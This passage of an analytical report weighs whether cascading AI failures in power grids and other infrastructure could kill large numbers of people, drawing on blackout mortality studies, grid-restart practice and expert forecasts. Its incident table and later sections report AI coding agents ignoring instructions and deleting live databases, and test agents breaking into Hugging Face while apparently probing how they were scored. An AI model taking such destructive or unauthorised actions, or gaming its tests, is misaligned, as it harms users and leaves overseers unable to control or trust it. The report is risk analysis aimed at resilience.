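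| Virginia, July 2024 | Failed lightning protection | Data centres shared a rule | Added to demand | Hours | High voltage; no blackout | Grid operators |
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent ignored an instruction | None beyond one database | Chose the deletion | Not given | Data temporarily lost | User restored the data |
| AWS, October 2025 | Two programs in conflict | Dependent services and backlogs | None reported | 14.5 hours | Many apps and websites failed | Engineers |
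| Kiro, December 2025 | Deletion of a live system | None beyond one service | Reportedly chose the deletion | 13 hours | One cost-tracking tool down | Not given |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Substation fire | Cars queued for confirmation | Drove the cars and asked for help | Service paused overnight | Blocked streets | Waymo paused the service |
| Amazon shopping, March 2026 | Bad advice in one of four incidents | Not given | Gave the advice | Up to 6 hours | Lost sales | Not given |
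| Wuhan, March 2026 | Unexplained system failure | Many cars stopped together | Drove the cars; role in the fault unknown | Up to 2 hours for passengers | Trapped passengers; minor collisions | Staff and police |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent misread a task | Database, backups, then customers | Chose the deletion | 30 hours | Lost bookings and records | Not given |
| Virginia, July 2026 | Failed power line | Voltage rise disconnected more data centres | Added to demand | 9 minutes to rebalance | Voltage and frequency swings | Grid operators |

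An AI agent chose the harmful action in two of these 11 cases, and reportedly in a third. Each did its direct damage inside a single company's systems. The failures that spread furthest, at CrowdStrike and AWS, involved fixed rules or ordinary software. None of the 11 combines an AI decision with a cascade through several companies' AI systems, which is what the argument for catastrophe requires. But an agent with as much access as CrowdStrike's updates could do damage on the same scale, so the agent incidents may have been small mostly because companies have given agents little access so far.

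People ended seven of the 11 incidents, and an automatic pause ended the flash crash. How the other three ended isn't in the published accounts. The fastest failures left no time to intervene, so people could only deal with the consequences. The PocketOS agent took nine seconds, and the Virginia data centres disconnected 16 seconds after the first dip. Existing separation, such as AWS's division into regions, did more than human intervention to limit the initial damage.

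### Which incidents become public

These 11 cases are not a random sample, so "three in 11" is not an estimate of how often AI causes outages in general. Companies have little reason to publish small failures. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon wrote an internal report on the Kiro incident but never released it. AWS's public list of detailed reports on its largest outages has only one each for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

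There are probably many more incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did harm without an attacker. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of British firms reported an agent that had affected their business or customers. Cyera sells security software, and the survey appears to come from Dataiku, which sells AI tools. "Gone rogue" could also mean anything from a badly worded email to a deleted database.

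News coverage can create the opposite bias. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted its live database by mistake, and several backup methods turned out not to work. Mistakes like this rarely make headlines unless the company is well known, but an AI agent that does the same thing is news. Suppose agents delete 100 live databases a year and engineers delete 1,000. If reporters cover one in five of the agents' deletions and one in 500 of the engineers', the public will hear of 20 by agents and two by engineers, so agents will seem to cause ten times as many deletions as engineers when they cause a tenth as many.

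Large outages are much harder to hide than small ones, so the lack of any known disaster caused by AI agents is fairly good evidence that none has happened. The lack of published near misses is very weak evidence that there were none. Even when an outage is public, its cause can stay secret, as in Wuhan, and a company that blames "user error" may leave out what its AI did. Aviation partly solves this problem through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976, which gives pilots and controllers some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. A similar system for AI could record cases where a model recommended opening the wrong valve and an operator noticed in time, including which model it was.

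## What past infrastructure collapses did to people

In the 11 incidents, people mostly lost time, money and data. Power failures have done far more harm. Because water systems, hospitals and telephones all need electricity, past blackouts are the best available guide to how many people an AI-driven cascade could kill. Investigators have not blamed AI for any of the blackouts described here.

Officials can count a disaster's deaths by adding up the death certificates that name it, but this misses indirect deaths, such as that of a man whose heart failed while his ambulance was stuck at a junction where the traffic lights were out. Statisticians instead estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect for that season and weather. These estimates include indirect deaths but have wide margins of error.

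### Four collapses

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 55 million people between New York City and Ontario, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number predicted by a statistical model built on data from 1987 to 2005. Accidental deaths were 122 percent higher than expected (range 28 to 287 percent) and deaths from disease were 25 percent higher (range 12 to 41 percent), for a total of about 90 excess deaths.

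The Texas blackout of February 2021 was smaller but lasted longer, in freezing weather. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the grid standards body (NERC), describes how power stations failed in the cold just as demand reached a winter record. Operators cut off customers to keep the grid in balance. Some of those cuts stopped equipment that supplied gas to power stations, a real case of two networks that depend on each other. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days.

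The grid came close to total collapse. At one point, its frequency fell below a limit, and operators had nine minutes to raise it before about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have started to disconnect automatically. The frequency stayed below the limit for a little over four minutes.

Texas's final count for the 2021 winter storm was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022) lists 161 from hypothermia, 25 from illnesses that the storm made worse, for instance by interrupting dialysis or oxygen, 22 on icy roads, 19 from carbon monoxide and 10 from fires. The road deaths would probably have happened even without the power outages. But the count may also have missed many deaths. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate, made when the official count was 151, that the true number was four or five times that, or roughly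 600 to 750.

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in less than 90 seconds. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, calls it the first blackout of its kind. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which explains the mechanism in the final report, power plants disconnected to protect themselves as the voltage rose, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The grid lost more than 2,500 megawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. Automatic defences worked as designed, but their designers had planned for power shortages rather than excess voltage. Some equipment could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch it on by hand and did not have time.

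Officials reported eight deaths from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days (range 28 to 300) and found no clear excess in Portugal. Over the full week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. The estimate may have fallen because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, but the range is too wide to confirm this. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* used a different model and estimated 84 excess deaths on the first day after the blackout and 83 on the second.

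Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's electricity grid on 20 September 2017. Restoring power to most residents took more than 200 days, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, and after a month only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power again. The first official count was 64 deaths. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* reports that a study for the island's government raised this to 2,975, and that a later review of the competing methods estimated 3,000 to 3,500. In a separate household survey by Nishant Kishore and colleagues, families attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

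### Why duration matters more than area

| Collapse | People without power | Duration | Estimated deaths | Deaths per million affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 46 million | Up to 16 hours | 167 | 4 |
| New York City, 2003 | About 8 million | About a day | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | More than 4.5 million | Up to 4 days | 246 | 55 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | About 3.3 million | Months | 2,975 | 900 |

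The Iberian blackout affected about 15 times as many people as the one in Puerto Rico, but killed far fewer. The events differed in weather as well as duration. A hurricane and a hard freeze also kill people directly, and Spain's weather that day was mild. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study of a 2019 typhoon blackout in Tokyo that found 11 percent more deaths in the first three days. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, which also studied the Tokyo area, found little effect on deaths and noted that an outage's timing and cause matter too. Even so, weather is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference in death rates.

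How long a collapse lasts matters because people survive the first days on stored supplies, such as diesel for hospital generators, water in water towers, and food in kitchens. Accredited American hospitals must plan for 96 hours without outside support, but they don't have to store enough fuel for that long, and their plan can be to evacuate.

How long supplies last depends on deliveries. A hospital with four days of fuel can run for eight days if trucks replace half of what it burns, and for 40 days if they replace 90 percent. A blackout makes deliveries harder, because filling stations need electricity to pump fuel and drivers need working telephones to find out where to take it.

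Services also fail together. In Texas, power cuts and burst pipes lowered water pressure, and officials told more than 14 million people to boil their water, which is hard without power or gas. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. In Puerto Rico, dialysis centres ran short of generator fuel and clean water at the same time, and some brought in water filters and generators from the mainland.

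That outside help makes it hard to extrapolate from Puerto Rico to a larger collapse. If everyone on Earth faced the island's death rate, about 7 million people would die, which is below the 10 million that Bostrom and Ćirković use as a threshold. But in a worldwide collapse there would be no mainland to send generators, so the rate would almost certainly be higher, though nobody has good data on how much higher.

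### How common very large blackouts are

Blackout records have heavy tails, as the branching model predicts for systems near its threshold. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* analysed 646 North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. Among the larger ones, a blackout ten times as big was only about ten times as rare.

Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outages at five American utilities over 6 to 17 years. They estimated what each event cost customers and fitted a curve to the most expensive ones. The chance that such an event costs more than c is

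P(cost > c) = (c / c₀)^(−α)

where c₀ is the cost at which an event counts as large, and α measures how quickly larger events become rarer. It ranged from 0.73 to 1.47. At an α of 0.75, an event ten times as costly is less than six times as rare, so the biggest events do most of the total damage. For an α of 1 or less, the curve has no finite average. In practice, this means that a utility's average cost per large event depends mostly on the worst event it happens to have had so far. Ahmad and Dobson conclude that there is no typical large blackout.

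They take a total blackout lasting a month as a rough upper limit. Extending the curves that far shows how little they can establish:

| Utility | α | Worst event on record, averaged over all customers | Implied frequency of an event as costly as a month-long total blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility 3 | 0.75 | About 11 hours without power | Once in 160 years |
| Utility 5, mostly urban | 1.47 | About 16 minutes | Once in a million years |

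For Utility 3, the statistical uncertainty in α alone gives a range of about 70 to 400 years. The curve could also bend somewhere between 11 hours and a month, because a utility that has been down for a week gets help from other utilities and the army. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) acknowledges considerable uncertainty in extrapolating like this, but argues that ignoring the largest blackouts would be worse. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) says the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet.

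Other data suggest a less extreme tail. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) measures blackouts by the number of customers affected and finds that their average size is finite. It attributes the distribution of blackout sizes to the distribution of city sizes, since a fault that cuts off a city affects everyone who lives there. But the duration of blackouts may also have a heavy tail. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) describes 14 years of restoration times at the Bonneville Power Administration, a grid operator in the American Northwest, where long repairs were slightly more common than even a heavy-tailed curve predicted.

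These records all come from grids that people could repair and restart. They are a reason to take very large blackouts seriously, but we can't infer from them how often an AI failure would cause one.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start, for pumps, fans and controls. A grid that has lost everything therefore depends on black-start plants, which FERC describes as designed to start without support from the grid. A restart goes roughly like this:

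1. A black-start plant, often a hydroelectric station or a gas turbine, starts from its own batteries or a diesel engine.
2. Engineers connect it to a larger power station, which uses the electricity to start.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand matched. The result is an island, a small grid that runs by itself.
4. They bring neighbouring islands into step with one another and join them.

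In Spain, eight islands (isolated sections of the grid) were running about three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. Several others failed in at least six areas, which engineers had to restore from neighbouring ones. France and Morocco also supplied power. Portugal's grid was back by 00:22 and Spain's by about 04:00, and by 07:00 supply met 99.95 percent of normal demand, according to the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

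The expert panel found that the work had been slower because some black-start plants were hard to start, telephone systems failed at power stations and local network companies, and solar panels that nobody could control made the islands unstable. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, and at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't use public networks.

Black-start plants can also fail for the same reason as the grid they are meant to restart. Having many of them gives much less protection if they all depend on the same pipeline and it freezes. *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* reports that 82 percent of the state's 28 black-start plants, all fuelled mainly by gas, had an outage or reduced output during the February 2021 storm. If the grid's frequency had stayed low for another five minutes, Texas might have needed them all, and the blackout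 could have lasted weeks. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) reports that more than 150 black-start units, with a capacity of about 19,000 megawatts, had outages during a storm in the eastern United States in December 2022.

The evidence on manual operation is more encouraging. FERC (2017) asked eight utilities what they would do if a blackout also disabled the computers that monitor and control their grids. All eight said they could still restart. They would send staff to substations to read instruments and operate switches, and power station operators would control the frequency from their own equipment. If a computer fault might still be spreading, some would keep the restarted sections of their grids separate for longer so that a second failure couldn't bring down everything.

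The utilities also said a manual restart would take longer, need more people and depend heavily on voice communication. Some worried that satellite telephones would be overloaded. The utilities were volunteers, chosen partly for their experience of disasters, and the study relied on their plans and interviews, not on an actual restart. It is good evidence that well-prepared companies could restart manually in 2017, but weaker evidence about what other companies could do now.

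Physical damage takes much longer to repair than a software fault. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and delivery can take more than two years, so a utility that loses several must have spares or borrow them. Spain recovered within a day largely because its equipment had disconnected before it could burn out. An AI fault would usually leave the equipment intact too, but not always. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by repeatedly connecting it to a grid when the two were out of sync. They were simulating an attack, but a faulty controller with the same access could in principle send the same commands.

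### How AI could make recovery harder

If an AI runs a power grid well, the staff could lose the ability to run it themselves, even poorly, as they would need to for a few days during a restart. The evidence on lost skills comes mostly from other fields. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hands-on flying was mostly sound, but many had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what to do next. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but if AI use did cause it, it took only a few months.

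Grid operators probably face a similar risk. AI would take away their everyday practice in judging how much load a line can carry or which plant responds fastest, and they would need that judgement if their control screens stopped working. It would not change how they learn to restart a grid, since restarts are so rare that staff already learn them from simulators.

AI could also become part of the restart plan. Suppose a utility keeps its switching sequences in an AI assistant that runs in a data centre 500 kilometres away. The assistant might produce a better sequence than any engineer could, by accounting for which lines are damaged and which crews are available. But it needs power and a network, and the blackout may have cut off both. In that case, a printed sequence from last month would be far more useful, even though it would be worse on an ordinary day. Keeping a printed backup is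 an easy remedy, provided that someone tests it by disconnecting the assistant during a drill.

Customers' AI systems could also interfere with restoring power. An isolated section of the grid with 50 megawatts of generation can collapse if 20 megawatts of car chargers and heaters switch on as soon as they detect power. Uncontrolled solar installations caused a related problem in Spain, and the panel wants clear rules for when they may reconnect.

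The hardest case is an AI that nobody can switch off without losing the service, even if the AI doesn't resist being shut down. An F-16 fighter is unstable in flight and needs its computers to stay in the air, so its pilot has no manual mode. A grid could gradually become similarly dependent if AI coordinated millions of batteries, chargers and solar panels, and the utility had scrapped the older plants that people could run by telephone.

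Even then, staff could usually provide partial service. If they could meet only 40 percent of normal demand by hand, they could still keep hospitals and water pumps running and give everyone else a few hours of power a day. Deaths would probably be far fewer than in a total blackout. The most valuable manual fallback may therefore be a small one that staff have practised.

### Whether a long collapse could kill millions

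The most alarming estimate came in 2008 from William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that can damage electronics). At a House committee hearing, a congressman described a novel in which an electromagnetic pulse attack kills 90 percent of Americans within a year, and Graham testified that this was in the correct range. He reasoned that without modern infrastructure the country might support about 30 million people, as a mostly rural economy.

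This was an analogy rather than a model, and it assumes that the whole country loses its infrastructure for about a year, with few repairs and little help from abroad. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, disputed the first assumption in 2019, concluding that a single high-altitude explosion might black out a region of several states but was unlikely to black out the whole country. A software failure would normally do even less physical damage.

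Food shortages are the most plausible way for an infrastructure collapse to kill millions of people. Jessica Mörsdorf and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model to estimate how yields of four major crops would change if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure and, with it, most industry. In the model, yields fell by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Once those ran out, yields were 35 to 48 percent below normal, and up to 75 percent below normal in some regions.

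Whether that would cause mass starvation would depend on how people used and distributed the remaining crops. Humans directly eat only about 55 percent of the calories in the world's crops, and most of the rest goes to animals or fuel. Half a normal harvest could therefore come close to feeding everyone, if people ate the grain themselves and could move it to where it was needed. Moving it would be the difficult part, because fuel would be scarce and ports and payment systems would be down.

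Cuba and North Korea lost their supplies of cheap Soviet oil and fertiliser when the Soviet Union collapsed in the early 1990s. Cubans lost an average of about 5 percent of their body weight, but there was no mass famine. Floods and government policy made matters worse in North Korea, and the demographers Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimated that 600,000 to 1 million people died there. A long loss of fuel and industry can kill that many people, but the number of deaths depends a lot on how a government distributes what is left.

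### What each scale would require

| Scale | Closest precedent | What an AI-driven cascade would need |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | New York, Spain, Texas | A blackout of a large region for hours or days, even with a normal recovery |
| Thousands | Puerto Rico | Months without power for millions of people, though outside help arrives |
| 10 million | No infrastructure failure | Months without power, fuel and transport across much of the world, with failed restarts and little outside help |
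| A tenth of humanity | None | Worldwide loss of industry for a year or more, and a failure to share the remaining food |
| Irreversible collapse | None | All of the above, and survivors who can never rebuild |

An AI error that caused a blackout like Spain's would probably kill more than 50 people, enough to reach the first row, although the state laws that set that threshold don't cover ordinary malfunctions. It would be much harder for a software fault to reach the second row, because in Puerto Rico crews had to rebuild poles and lines across the whole island. To cause that much harm, a cascade of AI failures would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or strike a grid that people had forgotten how to restart.

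The third row requires four things to go wrong together: the failure crosses many countries' grids, restarts keep failing, manual fallback doesn't work, and stocks run out before help arrives. If each has a 10 percent chance once a major cascade has begun, and they are independent, all four happen in one cascade in 10,000. But heavy dependence on AI could cause all of them, by linking the grids, eroding skills and leaving restart plans stored on networks that go down. If a failure that crossed many grids made each of the other three 50 percent likely, the figure would be one in 80. These numbers are invented, but they show why keeping the safeguards independent matters more than making any one of them perfect.

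The outcome in the last row requires every region to fail and none to recover. Broken software alone wouldn't stop people from rebuilding, so permanent collapse would also require something like a war that began during the blackout or the AI with its own aims in Christiano's scenario.

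## Expert judgement on whether the danger is near or distant

Blackout records can't show how often AI failures would cause a collapse, so anyone planning for one has to rely partly on judgement. Some experts call the danger immediate and others call it long-term. "Long-term" can mean that the danger is many years away, or that it depends on much deeper reliance on AI than exists today, even if that reliance could develop soon.

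Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cascade becomes dangerous once AI controls 64 percent of a grid's flexible demand without human approval, and that it controls 2 percent now. If AI's share grows by a tenth each year, it will reach 64 percent in about 36 years. If it doubles every year, it will get there in five. The danger depends on deeper reliance in both cases, but a utility would have decades to prepare only in the first.

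Even if the danger is distant, preparation may have to start soon. If the danger were five years away, a utility that needs four years to retrain staff, rewrite its restart plans and install backup equipment would have to start within a year.

### The case that the danger is distant

People still hold most of the important controls. Only 2 percent of the British financial firms surveyed had agents that could act with little human involvement, and the FAA's SMART system only makes recommendations. Well-prepared utilities said in 2017 that they could restart a grid without their control computers. The recent failures of software and AI agents mostly lasted hours or days, and engineers could repair them. A cascade of AI errors could probably kill large numbers of people only if infrastructure worked quite differently from how it works today.

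The fullest argument that this change will be slow is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate the invention of an AI method from the making of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through society. Rapid invention doesn't make the later stages equally rapid. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but over more than two decades, because each round of driving had to be safe enough for real roads. A utility faces the same limit, since it can train an AI in a simulator but can't check the simulator's accuracy by repeatedly causing real blackouts.

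Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Even in less sensitive fields, many people can adopt AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

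They also think companies have good reasons to be careful. The driverless-car company Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence after safety problems and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. A system normally has to perform well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can give it to a narrow automatic tool and leave people in charge of the plant. Regulators can also respond when something goes wrong, as they did after the 2010 flash crash by introducing trading halts.

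This is a good argument against expecting unreliable AI to take over infrastructure suddenly, but one of the essay's examples weakens it. Epic, a medical records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly reflected doctors' own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but hospitals adopted this one with the flaw still in it.

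The point about incentives is strongest when the company that causes an accident pays for the damage. Suppose a utility can save $10 million by skipping a test, but this adds a 10 percent chance of a failure that would cost the utility $50 million and its neighbours $2 billion. The utility's expected loss is $5 million, so it profits from skipping the test, although the expected loss to everyone is $205 million. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets fail in this way and want regulators to make companies bear such costs. But they expect most accidents to cause mainly local harm, whereas a cascade spreads harm more widely.

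They also name three conditions that could prove their optimism wrong. A single company might become so dominant that its mistakes affect nearly everyone, for example if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and wiped the data on them. Many products might depend on one model and share its weaknesses, just as Windows computers in the 2000s shared weaknesses that let worms spread among them. Finally, adoption might outpace regulators. As of April 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they proposed the adoption rate as a key measure to track.

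### Updates to the argument since 2025

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against equating access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI in one survey, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Surveys of AI use in power companies could easily mislead in the same way.

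The same post gives air traffic control as an example of an institution stuck with mid-20th-century technology. Fourteen months later, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART nationwide, less than two months after launching it. The ground stop came three days after the announcement. An institution can evidently add AI quickly while replacing the underlying equipment slowly. Slow modernisation protects against new faults in AI but leaves the old equipment's faults in place.

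Some of the later updates are gloomier. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they don't expect a smooth transition and that poorly defended hospitals and power grids will be at real risk of cyberattack. Attackers can use AI against a utility that has never adopted any, so slow adoption protects a utility only from the mistakes of its own AI. They were replying to journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its risks are harder to foresee than those of earlier technologies.

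In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said in July that the framework holds unless there is a sharp break, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human institutions to limit the speed of change more than AI's abilities do. They call resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

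Others disagree about how much the early pattern proves. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting generative AI in a way so ordinary that it is boring. *AI is not normal technology* replies that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. That is logically correct, but it doesn't show that a faster phase is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong.

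### Ernest Davis's exception

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave one of the lowest estimates of danger. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within 200 years at less than one in a hundred. Long (2019), who interviewed him, explains that the project was collecting arguments from relatively optimistic people, so Davis was not meant to represent the whole field.

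Davis's figure does not cover unreliable AI in infrastructure, because he was talking about AI that becomes a threat by itself. In the same interview, he said that AI doing the wrong thing through inadvertence and incompetent design was a very large problem. He recommended designing for failure, as engineers do in other fields.

Davis thought it fairly easy to build an AI that people can switch off, unless its makers deliberately prevented this or switching it off would be very damaging. His example of the second exception was an AI controlling a power grid that couldn't work without it. He also remarked that Neolithic villagers could kill a visiting genius from 2019, however clever the genius was. This comparison is less reassuring if the villagers depend on the visitor for something essential, such as water. People could depend on an AI in this way even if it were neither very intelligent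 nor hostile, as long as nobody could replace it in time.

Davis also named evidence that would change his mind:

| What he would look for | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Startling progress in understanding, such as answering every question in a set that is easy for people and hard for computers | Nearly there. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8 percent of such questions right on one try |
| AI systems that naturally turn to malevolence or to purposes of their own | Partial evidence, from agents that broke rules while pursuing a task |
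| People developing such systems uncontrollably | Hard to judge, since he gave no threshold |

The evidence for the second row includes an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, which was single-minded but not malevolent.

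Davis had said he would be surprised if AI matched people across the board within 50 years. By his own standard, the new evidence should shorten that timeline. It has less bearing on his exception for power grids, because a utility can become dependent on a system that doesn't understand films or novels. No power grid is known to depend on AI to that degree yet.

### The case that the danger is near

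Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the 2019 book *Rebooting AI* with Davis, shares many of Davis's views about AI's limits but thinks the danger is much closer. In his March 2023 post *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he called the immediate worry "MAI risk," for mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used. He argued that power matters more than intelligence and often comes down to access, so a fool with nuclear codes could do more harm than a genius without them. He pointed to Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software.

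The idea applies well to infrastructure, since a load-forecasting model can cause a blackout only if somebody connects it to a system that can cause one. However, most of the harms in the post come from criminals and terrorists who use AI, not from ordinary mistakes. Marcus also did not estimate how likely the worst outcomes were. He mentioned 1 percent in a thought experiment, but wrote that nobody had any idea of the true figure.

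Marcus disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether companies will grant AI systems access before the systems have proved reliable. The evidence so far supports each side in different industries. Software companies gave coding agents enough access to delete live databases and backups, while banks and air traffic managers have mostly kept AI away from their most dangerous controls. Competition or staff shortages could erode that caution, but nobody has measured how quickly.

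Marcus sounded more urgent in October 2026. After reports that Anthropic's agents had also caused incidents, he compared such agents to cars with defective brakes and wanted companies to withdraw them until they could fix them (Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*). A recall would reduce the risk from agents with open-ended access, but not from a forecasting model that a utility runs without an internet connection.

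On 13 November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused Microsoft's outage. Microsoft's later report neither confirmed nor refuted the suspicion.

*Trust, but prepare*, an Axios column by VandeHei and Allen (2026), reports that government officials and AI experts expect disruption to continue for months. It lists several causes, including updates to ageing equipment, attacks, and hurried repairs of flaws that AI has found. The column suggests that readers keep some cash and emergency supplies at home. This is a forecast of a near danger, but a different one from AI systems making mistakes while they run infrastructure, because it could come true even if no utility ever let AI control its equipment.

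### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The most specific prediction of a near danger comes from Gartner (2026), a technology advisory firm, which predicted in February that misconfigured AI would "shut down national critical infrastructure" in a G20 country by 2028. Its example is a model that wrongly classifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions to protect the grid. Gartner analyst Wam Voster says the cause might be a flawed update or a misplaced decimal point. Gartner recommends a secure way for people to override the AI, realistic tests on a simulated copy of the system, and the ability to undo changes.

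The mechanism is plausible and the advice is sensible, but the announcement gives no probability and no method for arriving at the date. It also does not specify how many people would have to lose service or for how long, so a ten-minute shutdown of one city's metro might or might not count.

The forecast is easier to fulfil than it sounds because it refers to "a G20 country", so a failure in any of them would count. The G20 has 19 member countries, plus the European Union and the African Union. If each country had an independent 1 percent chance a year of a qualifying failure, the chance of at least one in two years would be 1 − 0.99^38, or about 32 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would be 86 percent. The forecast could therefore come true even if any particular country remained fairly safe.

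CybersecAsia reports criticism that the prediction appeared in a press release without a transparent method, and that it exaggerates the role of AI. Infrastructure failures rarely begin with AI errors alone. When criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline's office computers in 2021, for example, the operators stopped the flow of fuel themselves as a precaution. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, puts more blame on badly managed automated accounts, which let a single mistake spread. His company sells software for managing accounts, but his point is reasonable. It changes the remedy more than the danger, because an AI tool with too much access could still cause a port to shut down.

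Other specialists think Gartner is right to worry. Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026) quotes several consultants and security officers who believe industrial companies are adopting AI too quickly. One of them, Matt Morris, describes an AI monitoring a pressure valve whose normal readings slowly drift. An experienced manager might recognise the start of a serious fault, but the AI might treat each small change as normal. These specialists know the equipment, but they are a few people a reporter chose to quote, and some of them sell advice about the problem.

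### What surveys have asked

Surveys reach more people, but the well-known ones mostly cover other topics. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cites a poll of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings uses this to argue that extinction from AI is a remote prospect. The poll doesn't show that catastrophic infrastructure failure is also remote, because a cascade of ordinary errors doesn't require general intelligence.

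In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Two of the questions show how much depends on wording:

| What the question asked for | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

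Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Different respondents answered the two questions, and the more specific wording probably brought a vivid scenario to mind. The first question would cover a severe enough cascade of ordinary errors, but the answers don't show how much of the 5 percent anyone assigned to that.

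In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. The question did not distinguish ordinary malfunction from misuse or from AI that pursues its own aims. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups, so averaging their answers would hide the disagreement.

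The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with help from more than 100 experts, reviews evidence rather than polling experts, and it has no separate section on this risk.

A survey could use a finer classification, such as the four categories described in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025): misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The paper also notes that the categories in this field seem fairly subjective. An error that spreads through badly connected infrastructure would be both a mistake and a structural risk, so a survey using these categories would still need a question about the combination.

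### How earlier forecasts held up

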